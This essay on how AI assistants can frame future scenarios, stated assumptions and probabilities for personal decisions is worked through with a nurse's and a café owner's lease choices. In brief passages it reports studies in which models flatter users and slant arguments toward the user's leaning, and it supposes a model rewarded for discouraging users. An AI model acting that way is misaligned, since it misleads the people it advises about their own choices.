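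Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added them and found that models' answers were more alike than people's in all 13 languages it tested. Answers from different models varied more than repeated answers from the same model, but less than answers from different people. If the nurse asks two assistants and gets the same three futures, she should not treat the second answer as independent confirmation.

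Asking a model to play several experts may not help much either. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested this with economic forecasts. The model's forecasts were about as accurate as human forecasters' but varied far less from one expert to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found that prompting reliably made open-ended answers more varied. Asking for different outcomes, such as a promotion that harms the relationship, may work better than asking for different experts.

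An assistant that agrees with a user could hide the costs of a future she hopes for. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten of 30 tasks each, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some participants then discussed the decision with an AI, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

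Even so, the conversations moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The AI's arguments were slanted but evidently informative enough to change people's minds. This suggests that an assistant writing scenarios would mention some drawbacks of Bristol to an excited nurse, but fewer than to a reluctant one.

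The evidence on tone is weaker. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that characters in model-written group conversations were more optimistic than real people, and agreed with and praised one another more. If the same happens in scenarios, the nurse's future colleagues and landlord in Bristol will seem easier to deal with than they really are.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, seem to offer a more direct test. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. Their score is

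skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They interpret a positive score as optimism, but the score can't show whether a model is hopeful or gloomy. The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the result. A model that puts success at 75% and failure at 40% scores +15, as does one that puts success at 40% and failure at 75%. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7. These scores show only that most models' probabilities add up to more than 100%, as those of Tetlock's experts did.

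They also added one sentence of encouraging or discouraging background, such as whether a company's founder had ten years' experience in the industry or had never run a start-up. The estimates with good and bad background differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Some of that difference is justified, since experience matters. But a user who mentions only the encouraging facts may get much more favorable odds than one who mentions only the worrying ones. The assistant should therefore ask about reasons the plan might fail before it assigns probabilities to the branches.

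### When neither option is better

Good scenarios may leave the nurse as torn as before. She could score every result in points when she compared the lease with the room, but some decisions may have no such score.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses choices in which each option is better in some ways, but neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that this doesn't make them equally good. Suppose the nurse thinks that neither Leeds nor Bristol is better. If they were exactly equal, an extra £200 a year from the Bristol hospital would make Bristol better. If she still thinks neither is better after the raise, the two weren't equal to begin with. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but none of "better", "worse" and "equal" describes the result.

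The nurse's choice may be hard only because she doesn't know enough. If one city would be far better for her and she can't tell which, £200 wouldn't settle the matter either. Chang answers with a choice where the person has all the facts. Someone who has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie can find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier after whipped cream improves the pie. This makes it plausible that some choices are hard for reasons other than ignorance. The example is less convincing about a city where the nurse has never lived. Other philosophers explain hard choices by the vagueness of "better" or by values that can't be compared at all.

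The assistant can help her without settling this debate by asking whether anything she could find out by Friday would decide the matter. If so, it should help her find out. If not, it should tell her that more research will only postpone the decision.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, builds on Chang's distinction between drifting into an option and committing to it. Someone who commits decides to stand behind some feature of the option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. For example, a person torn between medicine and philosophy might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. According to Villiger, a conversation with an AI can prompt such a reason, or the AI's text can contain one that the person recognises and adopts. But she has not committed if she simply does what the AI recommends.

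Villiger worries mainly that an AI will mistake a hard choice for an easy one. It might tell the nurse that Bristol is better, or that the options are equal and she may as well toss a coin. Either way, she would miss the chance to decide what she wants to stand for. He suggests warning signs, including values that differ in kind and options that are each better in some important way. An assistant that notices these could write, "I don't think either choice is a mistake. Choosing Bristol would mean putting your career first for two years, and choosing Leeds would mean putting the people you already have first. Which would you rather stand behind?"

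### When balance is false

This approach could lead assistants to invent a benefit for every disaster and a drawback for every good idea, because the instruction "include a success that costs something" is easy to follow badly. Suppose a user asks about borrowing at 400% interest to pay for a holiday. A scenario in which she falls into debt but learns to budget does include both good and bad results, but it makes a terrible loan look like a reasonable gamble.

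A scenario should include a drawback or benefit only if it is credible and large enough to affect the user's choice or preparations. Outcomes of very different size shouldn't get equal space. Some futures are good or bad in nearly every way, especially when one event causes the rest. If the nurse's ward closes, she could lose her job, her savings and her reason for being in Bristol within the same month, and the assistant should describe that scenario as bad.

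The same test applies to whole scenarios. The Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth partly to provide "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". The earlier set may well have been too gloomy, in which case the new scenario corrects it. But the office doesn't estimate how likely any of the five scenarios is, so readers can't tell whether the balance reflects the evidence or only a wish to include a hopeful future.

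## How should assumptions and uncertainty be put into words?

Suppose the assistant has chosen good branches for the nurse and then writes, "Assuming your job goes well, there's a realistic possibility that the two-year lease will save you money." She can't tell from this what has to go well, how likely a saving is, or what would show that the assistant had been wrong. The assistant can fix all three problems without writing much more.

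### What the answer takes for granted

An answer about the future usually depends on four kinds of assumption.

| Kind | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the user | She could pay two months' rent on an empty flat | Ask her |
| Causal belief | A short-staffed ward promotes people sooner | Ask someone who works there |
| Trend taken to continue | Energy bills keep rising at the recent rate | See how steady the trend has been |
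| Date of the information | The hospital hasn't announced a closure since the assistant's information ends | Search the news or phone the hospital |

The date of the assistant's information is easy to overlook because nothing in the answer marks it as an assumption. A language model is trained on text up to some date and has no information about later events unless it searches the web. If the hospital announced a merger last month, an answer based on older text could be well reasoned and still wrong. The assistant can say, "The latest report I found on this hospital is from March."

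### Finding the assumptions that matter

RAND researchers developed a test for assumptions around 1990, when the end of the Cold War had upset the US Army's long-range plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as important if the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption turned out to be false. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The Army had spent a lot of money preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces. Yet the assumption that it would have allies failed the test, unlike the assumption that its long-range weapons would work, because the Army's plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone.

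The assistant can find key assumptions in the same way, by supposing each one false and checking whether the nurse's best choice changes. If energy bills doubled, she would pay more in either flat, so her best choice would probably stay the same. The ward staying open is a key assumption, because if it closed, the lease would go from 50 points better than the room to 550 points worse.

A key assumption must also be able to fail. The nurse's plan depends on Bristol still having hospitals in two years, but she doesn't need a warning about that. The later book version, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the assumptions to watch "load-bearing" and "vulnerable".

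Checking only the assumptions that someone has written down can miss the most important ones. Dewar and colleagues read the Army's planning documents, interviewed the people who wrote them, and settled with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. They printed nine as examples and judged that, of those, only the unstated ones arguably passed their test. They suggest starting from a choice in the plan and asking what would make it the right one. For example, the advice to sign the lease is right only if the nurse stays for most of a year, an assumption the assistant may never have stated.

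Testing assumptions one at a time can miss failures that matter only in combination. The nurse might manage if she lost her overtime, or if she had to pay a second rent while her partner is stuck in Leeds, but not if both happened. The assistant should also test pairs of assumptions that are likely to fail together.

If an assistant lists twenty correct assumptions, the nurse still has to work out which two should affect what she does on Friday, which is the work she wanted help with. Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many, but they also warn planners against shortening the list too early, and want an organisation's leaders to approve what gets dropped. In a chat, the user has that role, so the assistant can search widely for assumptions, state the two or three that could change her choice, and offer the others if she wants them.

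Nobody has shown that this method leads to better decisions. Dewar and colleagues say that no short-term evidence could prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. The test is still worth using because an assumption can improve a choice only by changing it.

### From an assumption to a signpost

The phrase "assuming your ward stays open" is easy to skip and leaves out what happens if the ward closes. Conditional statements can cover both cases: "If your ward stays open, the lease is the better deal. If it closes within a year, you'd be much better off with the room."

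The assistant should then give her a way to find out which case she is in. This signpost should name an event and a date, as in "Check whether the hospital's January board papers propose closing the ward," rather than offer general advice like "Keep an eye on the hospital's finances."

The signpost's date has to leave her time to act. If the lease lets her leave after 12 months with two months' notice, she has to decide by the end of month ten, so a signpost in month eleven comes too late. Dewar and colleagues pair signposts with two kinds of action. A shaping action makes an assumption more or less likely to hold, such as her partner applying for a transfer now instead of waiting. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as asking for the break clause when she negotiates the lease.

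### What readers understand by "likely"

The assistant also has to say how likely each case is. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, which asked them to give a percentage for each of 19 probability phrases. The table shows some of the results, as calculated in *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026). The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the answers.

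| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

People disagreed most about "realistic possibility", the phrase in the assistant's sentence about the lease. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* gives its official UK meaning as a 40–50% chance, but the typical reader takes it to mean something more likely. Most of the people who gave their background were native English speakers, so language difficulties explain little of the disagreement.

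A misunderstanding of this kind preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were favourable. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

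People can also read the same phrase as a different probability depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people read a phrase as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. "A small chance that the ward closes" may therefore sound more likely than "a small chance that the bus is late". Teigen (2025) points out that "a chance" and "a possibility" emphasise that something may happen, whereas other expressions emphasise that it may not. If an assistant writes "there's a chance you'll be promoted" and "there's some doubt about the transfer", the odds could be equal, but the user will probably feel hopeful about the promotion and worried about the transfer.

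Language models don't use these words quite as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that people and 19 models gave for eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave higher figures. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the uncertainty words in a model's answers showed which answers were wrong. Interpreted with their usual human meanings, the words were better than guessing in seven of eight tests and worse in the eighth, which used GPT-4o on school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that an assistant's "probably" matches its accuracy.

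Readers understand a probability word much better when a number accompanies it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by phrases such as "very unlikely". On average, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions and a pop-up definition made little difference. The improvement from brackets isn't surprising, since people had just read the range, but their answers still fell about a third short of full overlap.

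### How precise should the number be?

Many intelligence analysts avoid numbers for the same reason as scenario planners, but vaguer wording makes forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues rounded tournament forecasts into two, three and seven categories. Two categories correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is probably true. Three correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale running from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much rounding worsened the Brier score on the median question.

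| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Trained, working in groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |

Rounding probabilities into broad categories reduces the best forecasters' accuracy the most, because they often give probabilities near 0% or 100%. If someone gives a 3% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0009. With only two categories, the 3% is rounded to 25%, the midpoint of the lower category, and the squared error becomes 0.0625, almost 70 times as large.

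Rounding to seven categories made most forecasters only slightly less accurate, which seems to favour words, but the real loss is probably larger than the table shows. Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, as if every reader knew the official scale, and Kucharski's quiz suggests that most readers don't. The forecasters also answered an average of 76 days before a question closed, much less than the nurse's two years.

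The study doesn't support a figure as precise as "73%" either, because the average superforecaster's accuracy benefited from only about eleven probability categories, roughly one for every ten percentage points. For a personal decision, an assistant should usually be no more precise than "about 70%".

The assistant also has to say what the percentage refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from its source. Several switched between meanings. Most preferred percentages to labels like "high", partly because percentages seemed exact, and that apparent exactness is what critics of numbers worry about. "About a 70% chance that you'll still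 be in Bristol next December" leaves less room for confusion because it names the event.

Two people can both say 50% with very different evidence. Nobody expects to revise the 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads, but a 50% chance that the nurse's partner gets a transfer could become 90% after one phone call. A range can show this difference. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that her ward closes at about 10%, but thinks anything from 5% to 20% is reasonable. The plain lease is better than the room at 5% and worse at 20%, so phoning the hospital could change her choice.

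With these changes, the sentence about the lease becomes:

"The lease saves you money if you stay at least 11 months, assuming the landlord would need two months to find a new tenant. I'd put the chance that you stay that long at about 70%, and anything from 60% to 80% is reasonable. That chance depends mainly on your ward staying open and your partner getting a transfer. My latest information on the hospital is from March, so I'd ask the ward manager before Friday whether a closure is planned. If you sign and your partner has no interview by 1 March, I'd start looking for someone who could take over the flat."

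This is longer, but each addition gives her something to check, correct or do.

### Longer explanations and trust

Extra length that doesn't help the reader can do harm. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the possible answers. Participants couldn't see these probabilities.

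People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with about 59 to 60% for people's confidence (guessing would give 50%).

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but they didn't get better at spotting the wrong ones. An assistant that lists twenty assumptions may therefore seem more reliable without making its weak points easier to find, though this is an extrapolation because the experiment used factual questions, not advice.

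Wording, unlike length, helped people judge the accuracy of answers. They did better when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which "I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, they still didn't choose better answers, probably because few of them knew the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. The nurse has an advantage because she can phone the hospital to check.

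She may not check for herself if the assistant seems to have done it for her. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing how uncertain an AI's answer was. People agreed with the AI more when uncertainty was marked on individual words. When it was marked on the relations between things in the answer, they clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying on the AI more. An assistant that is unsure about the ward should therefore tell her whom to ask, as well as giving the percentage.

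Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without a confidence label or sources. These additions slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. First impressions matter more in personal decisions than in most tests, because someone like the nurse won't learn whether the answer is right before she signs.

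### When to ask first

A missing fact about the user can be a key assumption too. The assistant should ask about it before recommending anything if the answer could change the recommendation, the user can easily supply it, and a mistake would be hard to undo. The question "Does the lease have a break clause?" meets all three conditions. At a 10% chance of closure, the lease is better than the room only if it has one. She can find out by looking at the contract, and signing would commit her for two years if there is no such clause.

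"Is your ward going to close?" matters just as much, but she probably doesn't know. The assistant should state an assumption, answer on that basis, and suggest that she find out. If a fact has only two or three likely values, the assistant can cover each of them: "If you have about £2,200 set aside, you could afford to leave early. If you don't, I'd avoid the lease." This also means she doesn't have to disclose her finances.

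When the stakes are low or the user is only exploring, a quick answer with stated assumptions is usually better than a list of questions. The key assumption should come before the recommendation, where the user is more likely to notice if it's wrong. For example, a user can quickly correct "I'm assuming you'd move back to Leeds if the ward closed."

### Forecasts that change what people do

Some forecasts affect their own outcome. Suppose the nurse asks whether she'll become a ward sister within two years. Her chance is 50% if she takes a leadership course and 15% if she doesn't. If the assistant tells her "about 15%", she may decide the course isn't worth the trouble, which would make 15% correct. "About 50%" would also be correct if she enrolled after hearing it.

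Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated over many users who reacted in these ways, but the discouraging one would leave far fewer people promoted. It would also get a better Brier score, averaging about 0.13 against 0.25, because an outcome that rarely happens is easier to predict. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't influence the event. A developer who trained a model on such scores alone could reward it for talking people out of trying.

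The assistant can avoid most of this problem by making the forecast conditional on what she does: "About 50% if you take the course first, and about 15% if you don't." She can then see how much the course would improve her chances. The assistant shouldn't raise the 50% to 80% to motivate her, because she might turn down a safer job based on the inflated number.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. For example, a forecast of high emissions might lead people to cut them. Judging an assistant only by whether its predictions come true would count a successful warning as an error.

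Even a conditional forecast can discourage someone. A nurse who hears "15%", for example, may prepare less carefully for the interview. If the figure comes from a base rate, the assistant should say so: "About 15% of applicants without the course get the job. That's a figure for the whole group, and I don't know how well you interview."

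## What would a good answer look like?

Suppose a man who owns one café wants to open a second, and a landlord offers him a five-year lease on a site beside a planned tram stop. The landlord would also accept a break clause, at a higher rent. The owner sends an assistant his accounts and asks whether he should sign.

Suppose the tram has a 60% chance of opening within two years. A rival chain has a 50% chance of opening nearby if the tram opens by then, and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

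### A poor answer

The assistant could reply with a story:

> The first tram pulls in at ten past seven on a wet Monday, and by half past there's a queue to the door. The unit across the road is still empty, so everyone who wants coffee comes to you. Your new manager knows the regulars by name. By summer, trade is so steady that you've stopped checking the till every night. You sit by the window with a flat white and wonder why you ever hesitated.

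Nothing in it is far-fetched, but four things have to go right. The tram opens (60%), no rival follows it (50%), the manager turns out to be good (70%) and trade stays steady (80%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the story's probability is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168, or about 17%

The wet Monday and the flat white would lower the figure further, but they don't affect the owner's decision, so there is no reason to count them.

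Even with its true odds attached, the story wouldn't help him much to choose a lease. He does well in it with or without a break clause, and slightly better without one because the rent is lower, so if the story sways him, it will be toward the riskier lease.

### The four branches

The tram and the rival can each arrive or not, which gives four branches:

- Tram and rival: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%
- Tram alone: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%
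- Rival alone: 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%
- Neither: 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%

The next table gives his profit or loss over the five years, in thousands of pounds, compared with turning the shop down.

| Branch | Probability | Plain lease | Lease with break clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram and rival | 30% | 40 | 20 |
| Tram alone | 30% | 200 | 180 |
| Rival alone | 8% | −150 | −40 |
| Neither | 32% | −50 | −40 |
| Average | | 44 | 44 |

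The break clause adds £4,000 a year to the rent, so it costs him £20,000 if the tram comes and he stays. If the tram hasn't opened after two years, he can give six months' notice and leave, having lost about £40,000. On the plain lease he has to keep paying, and a rival would take many of his few customers.

Both leases have an average gain of £44,000. For the plain lease, the calculation in thousands of pounds is 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 200 − 0.08 × 150 − 0.32 × 50 = 44. He has a 40% chance of losing money with either lease, but the most he could lose is £150,000 on the plain lease and £40,000 on the one with the clause.

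To shorten its answer, an assistant might drop the 8% branch because it is the least likely. It would then have to scale up the other three to total 100%, and the plain lease would average 61 against 51 for the lease with the clause. Leaving out the loss that could close his business would create what seems like a clear reason to recommend the plain lease.

He probably wouldn't notice the gap. *Fault Trees* tested diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into categories, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out. Splitting one category into two also made it seem more important. An assistant that wrote separate branches for a late tram and a cancelled one could therefore make the bad outcomes seem more likely without changing any numbers.

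"Tram and rival" is the mixed-value branch. The owner makes some money, but he has to work much longer hours to keep his customers from switching to the chain. The £40,000 doesn't account for how those hours would affect him or his family.

### The reply

A good reply could fit all this into about 260 words:

> It depends on how much you could lose without having to close your present café:
>
> - Less than £40,000: I'd turn down both leases.
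> - £40,000 to £150,000: I'd sign only with the break clause.
> - More than £150,000: either lease is reasonable, since both average about £44,000 profit over five years.
>
> I'm assuming a 60% chance that the tram opens within two years. A rival chain has about a 50% chance of opening nearby if the tram opens, and 20% if it doesn't. I estimated the profits from your current accounts.
>
> | What happens | Chance | Plain lease | With break clause |
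> |---|---|---|---|
> | Tram and rival | 30% | +£40,000 | +£20,000 |
> | Tram, no rival | 30% | +£200,000 | +£180,000 |
> | Rival, no tram | 8% | −£150,000 | −£40,000 |
> | Neither | 32% | −£50,000 | −£40,000 |
>
> With a tram and a rival, you'd make some money but probably have to open from 6am to 9pm every day, which you may not want. The third case is unlikely, but I've included it because it could close your business.
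>
> If you could afford the larger loss, I'd ask the transport authority whether the line has all its funding before choosing. If it has, I'd put the tram at about 70% and take the plain lease. If not, I'd put it at about 50% and take the break clause. My latest information on the tram is from August.
>
> If you take the lease with the break clause from 1 January, I'd suggest two dates for your diary:
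>
> - 30 June 2028, to start planning to leave if there's no track outside the shop
> - 31 December 2028, to give notice if the tram isn't running

### Why each part is there

The **recommendation** comes first because the owner asked whether to sign. OpenAI seems to favour this order too. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update made ChatGPT more reliable at putting the most important information first when people ask for advice.

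The recommendation has three parts because the assistant doesn't know how much he can afford to lose. It could have asked him and waited, but the three ranges cover every answer he could give. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rulebook for its models, generally directed the assistant to take this approach by attempting an answer and mentioning what information would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task was too unclear.

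A single recommendation would have hidden the assistant's uncertainty about his savings. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on ambiguous social situations and found a similar problem. In 63 of 72 replies, the model recommended an action that made sense only under one reading of the situation, and the evidence didn't establish that reading. One user asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it. Gemini hedged about the reason, then recommended a gentle conversation, as if the problem were only awkwardness.

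The list includes "Turn down both leases" because the owner may be thinking only about which lease to sign. Forethought's draft guidance asks assistants to point out options users haven't considered. In its sample reply to the head of an AI company who is deciding whether to pause development, the assistant suggests a 90-day pause and asks under what conditions the company would stop on its own. The café reply gives its thresholds in pounds, which would have been hard to do in the sample reply.

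The most important assumption is the 60% chance that the tram line opens on time, which a real assistant should base on how often comparable lines did. The 2025 rulebook told the assistant not to use percentages for its uncertainty unless someone asked. But it also said to express uncertainty whenever that should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. Here the choice of lease can depend on whether the chance is 50% or 70%, and "likely" could mean either.

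OpenAI has updated the rulebook several times since then and reorganised it in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October version drops most of the style rules, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. That leaves more room for a reply like this one.

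The table lets the owner compare the leases in each future and replace any figure he disagrees with. The 8% is less exact than it looks because it comes from multiplying two rough guesses. If the chance of a rival if there is no tram were 10% or 30% instead of 20%, that branch's probability would be 4% or 12%. The reply keeps the 8% so that the rows add up to 100%.

**The long hours and the unlikely loss.** The reply mentions the hours because the money column makes "tram and rival" look like a modest success, and he may not see it that way. It leaves him to decide whether the hours are worth it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version under which the model can raise "overlooked consequences" but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a choice the user has made.

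The sentence about the third case keeps the reason for including it separate from its probability. It leaves out the empty shop and the letters from the bank because those details would make the loss more frightening without telling him anything new.

The reply suggests the phone call only to an owner who could afford the larger loss, because only he might change his decision after hearing the answer. The two dates are signposts. The first gives him six months to prepare, and the second is the last day he can give notice under the clause.

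### When the advice changes

Suppose the tram's probability is t and the other figures stay the same. If the tram opens, a rival is as likely as not, so the plain lease averages 120 and the lease with the clause averages 100. If it doesn't open, they average −70 and −40. Overall:

plain lease = 120t − 70(1 − t)

lease with break clause = 100t − 40(1 − t)

The plain lease has the better average when t is above 60%, and the lease with the break clause does when t is between about 29% and 60%. Below about 29%, he should turn down both, because even the lease with the clause loses money on average.

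An assistant that recommended the plain lease if the tram's chances were 61% and the other lease if they were 59% would be following the arithmetic correctly, but nobody can estimate those chances that precisely. The reply therefore calls either lease reasonable for an owner who can afford the loss, and advises him to find out about the funding.

The calculation changes if a £150,000 loss would also close his first café. Suppose that café is worth another £100,000 to him, so the 8% branch costs £250,000 on the plain lease. The next table shows the averages in thousands of pounds.

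| Chance that the tram opens | Plain lease | Plain lease, if the big loss closes his first café | Lease with break clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −13 | −27 | 2 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| 60% | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| 70% | 63 | 57 | 58 |
| 80% | 82 | 78 | 72 |

For this owner, the plain lease has the better average only if the tram's chances are above about 71%. The break clause is therefore still the right choice at both 50% and 70%, and the phone call about funding wouldn't change his decision.

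If the tram were 80% likely, the averages would favour the plain lease even for him, and a critic could call the reply's advice to insist on the clause too cautious. But he would still have a 4% chance of losing both cafés, and £100,000 may undervalue the business he lives on. In that case, the assistant should show him this trade-off and let him decide whether to take the risk.

### When to answer differently

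Most questions don't need a table. If the owner asks which of two oat milks to order next week, the assistant should name one and give a reason. He can change the order the week after, so reading a set of branches would take up more of his time than a mistake would.

Some small questions still depend on an important fact. *The Severance Problem* (2026) tests models on 30 requests for advice, ranging from what to have for dinner to whether to buy a house now. For each request, even the one about dinner, it lists two or three points that a reply has to raise or risk being unsafe. If the owner asks whether to add a peanut brownie to the menu, the reply can be two sentences long, but one should be about allergies.

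**Distressed users.** An owner who is worried about money still needs to know about the £150,000. In its 2025 rulebook, OpenAI told the assistant to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings and avoid unrealistic reassurance. The assistant could leave out the table until he wants it and write, "This is a lot to carry, and you don't have to settle it tonight. You could ask the landlord for another week and a break clause."

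Signs of a crisis call for a different reply. In one example from the rulebook, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply is to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone the user trusts, rather than look for flights. An owner who hasn't slept for two nights and wants to sign the lease before morning should get similar advice, because even an accurate table might encourage him to go ahead. If he hints that he might harm himself, the assistant should set the lease aside and help him reach someone immediately.

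If the user asks for fiction, such as "write me a scene from my new café's first year", the story about the first tram would be a good answer, and the assistant shouldn't attach odds to it. If the user then writes, "That settles it, I'm signing," he is treating the scene as evidence. The assistant should tell him that the story shows one way things could go, with a probability of about 17%, and offer to compare the leases.

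The bank will read a success story in a loan application as a projection, not as fiction. The assistant can help him make a strong case, but the case should include the assumption about the tram and what happens if the tram is late.

If the owner asks only for the chance that the new café makes money, the assistant should answer, "About 60%, and anything from 50% to 70% is reasonable." This is the same as the chance of a tram, because the café makes money in both branches with a tram and in neither of the branches without one.

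Adding the range probably won't make him ignore the number. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 people, most of them about upcoming sports games. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. These ranges were around quantities such as points and deaths, so the result may not fully apply to a range around a probability.

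But the 60% applies to both leases, so it doesn't help him choose between them. If he is about to base his choice on it, the assistant should add, "That's the same for both leases, but you could lose almost four times as much with the plain one."

### Are these replies too long and evasive?

A busy café owner who asked a yes-or-no question could fairly complain about getting a table in reply. OpenAI has been making ChatGPT's answers shorter. Its release notes describe an update in March 2026 that cut unnecessary caveats and another in May that reduced overly long or bullet-heavy replies. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that in October OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans.

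Length can also win an answer more trust than it deserves, as Steyvers and colleagues found. When the owner wants a quick answer, the assistant can use two sentences:

> I'd recommend signing only with the break clause, and only if you could afford to lose £40,000, because there's about a 40% chance that the tram is late and you lose that much. Without the clause you could lose £150,000, though I think the chance of that is below 10%.

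This keeps the recommendation, the condition it depends on and the loss that matters most. It leaves out the long hours, the dates and the phone call. It also doesn't tell a wealthier owner that the plain lease would be reasonable, but leaving that out does him little harm because the two leases have the same average.

The charge of evasiveness is weaker, at least when the reply gives odds. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception, described in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding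 adviser added "probably".

The criticism applies more to vague hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made users less confident and less willing to accept what the AI said, but no more accurate. "It depends on many factors" would probably have this effect on the owner, whereas he could check his accounts if the answer were "It depends on whether you could lose £150,000".

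He may not believe the two-sentence version. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a model's help, and 28 participants wrote that they had overruled the model when it gave no explanation. One said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Explanations raised accuracy from 67% to 78% overall, but when the model was wrong, people did worse if they had seen its explanation. They were also less likely to ask a follow-up question. The two-sentence version does give a reason, and it may leave him more inclined to question the 40%. If he does, the assistant can show him the table.

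## Do people decide better with an assistant's help?

Suppose the café owner follows the assistant's advice and signs the lease with the break clause. The assistant may have made his estimate of the tram's chances more accurate, increased his confidence in his choice, left him satisfied with the conversation, or improved the decision itself by helping him choose the lease that better suits his savings and the odds. He could gain any one of these without the others. For example, he might leave satisfied and confident but with a less accurate estimate than he started with.

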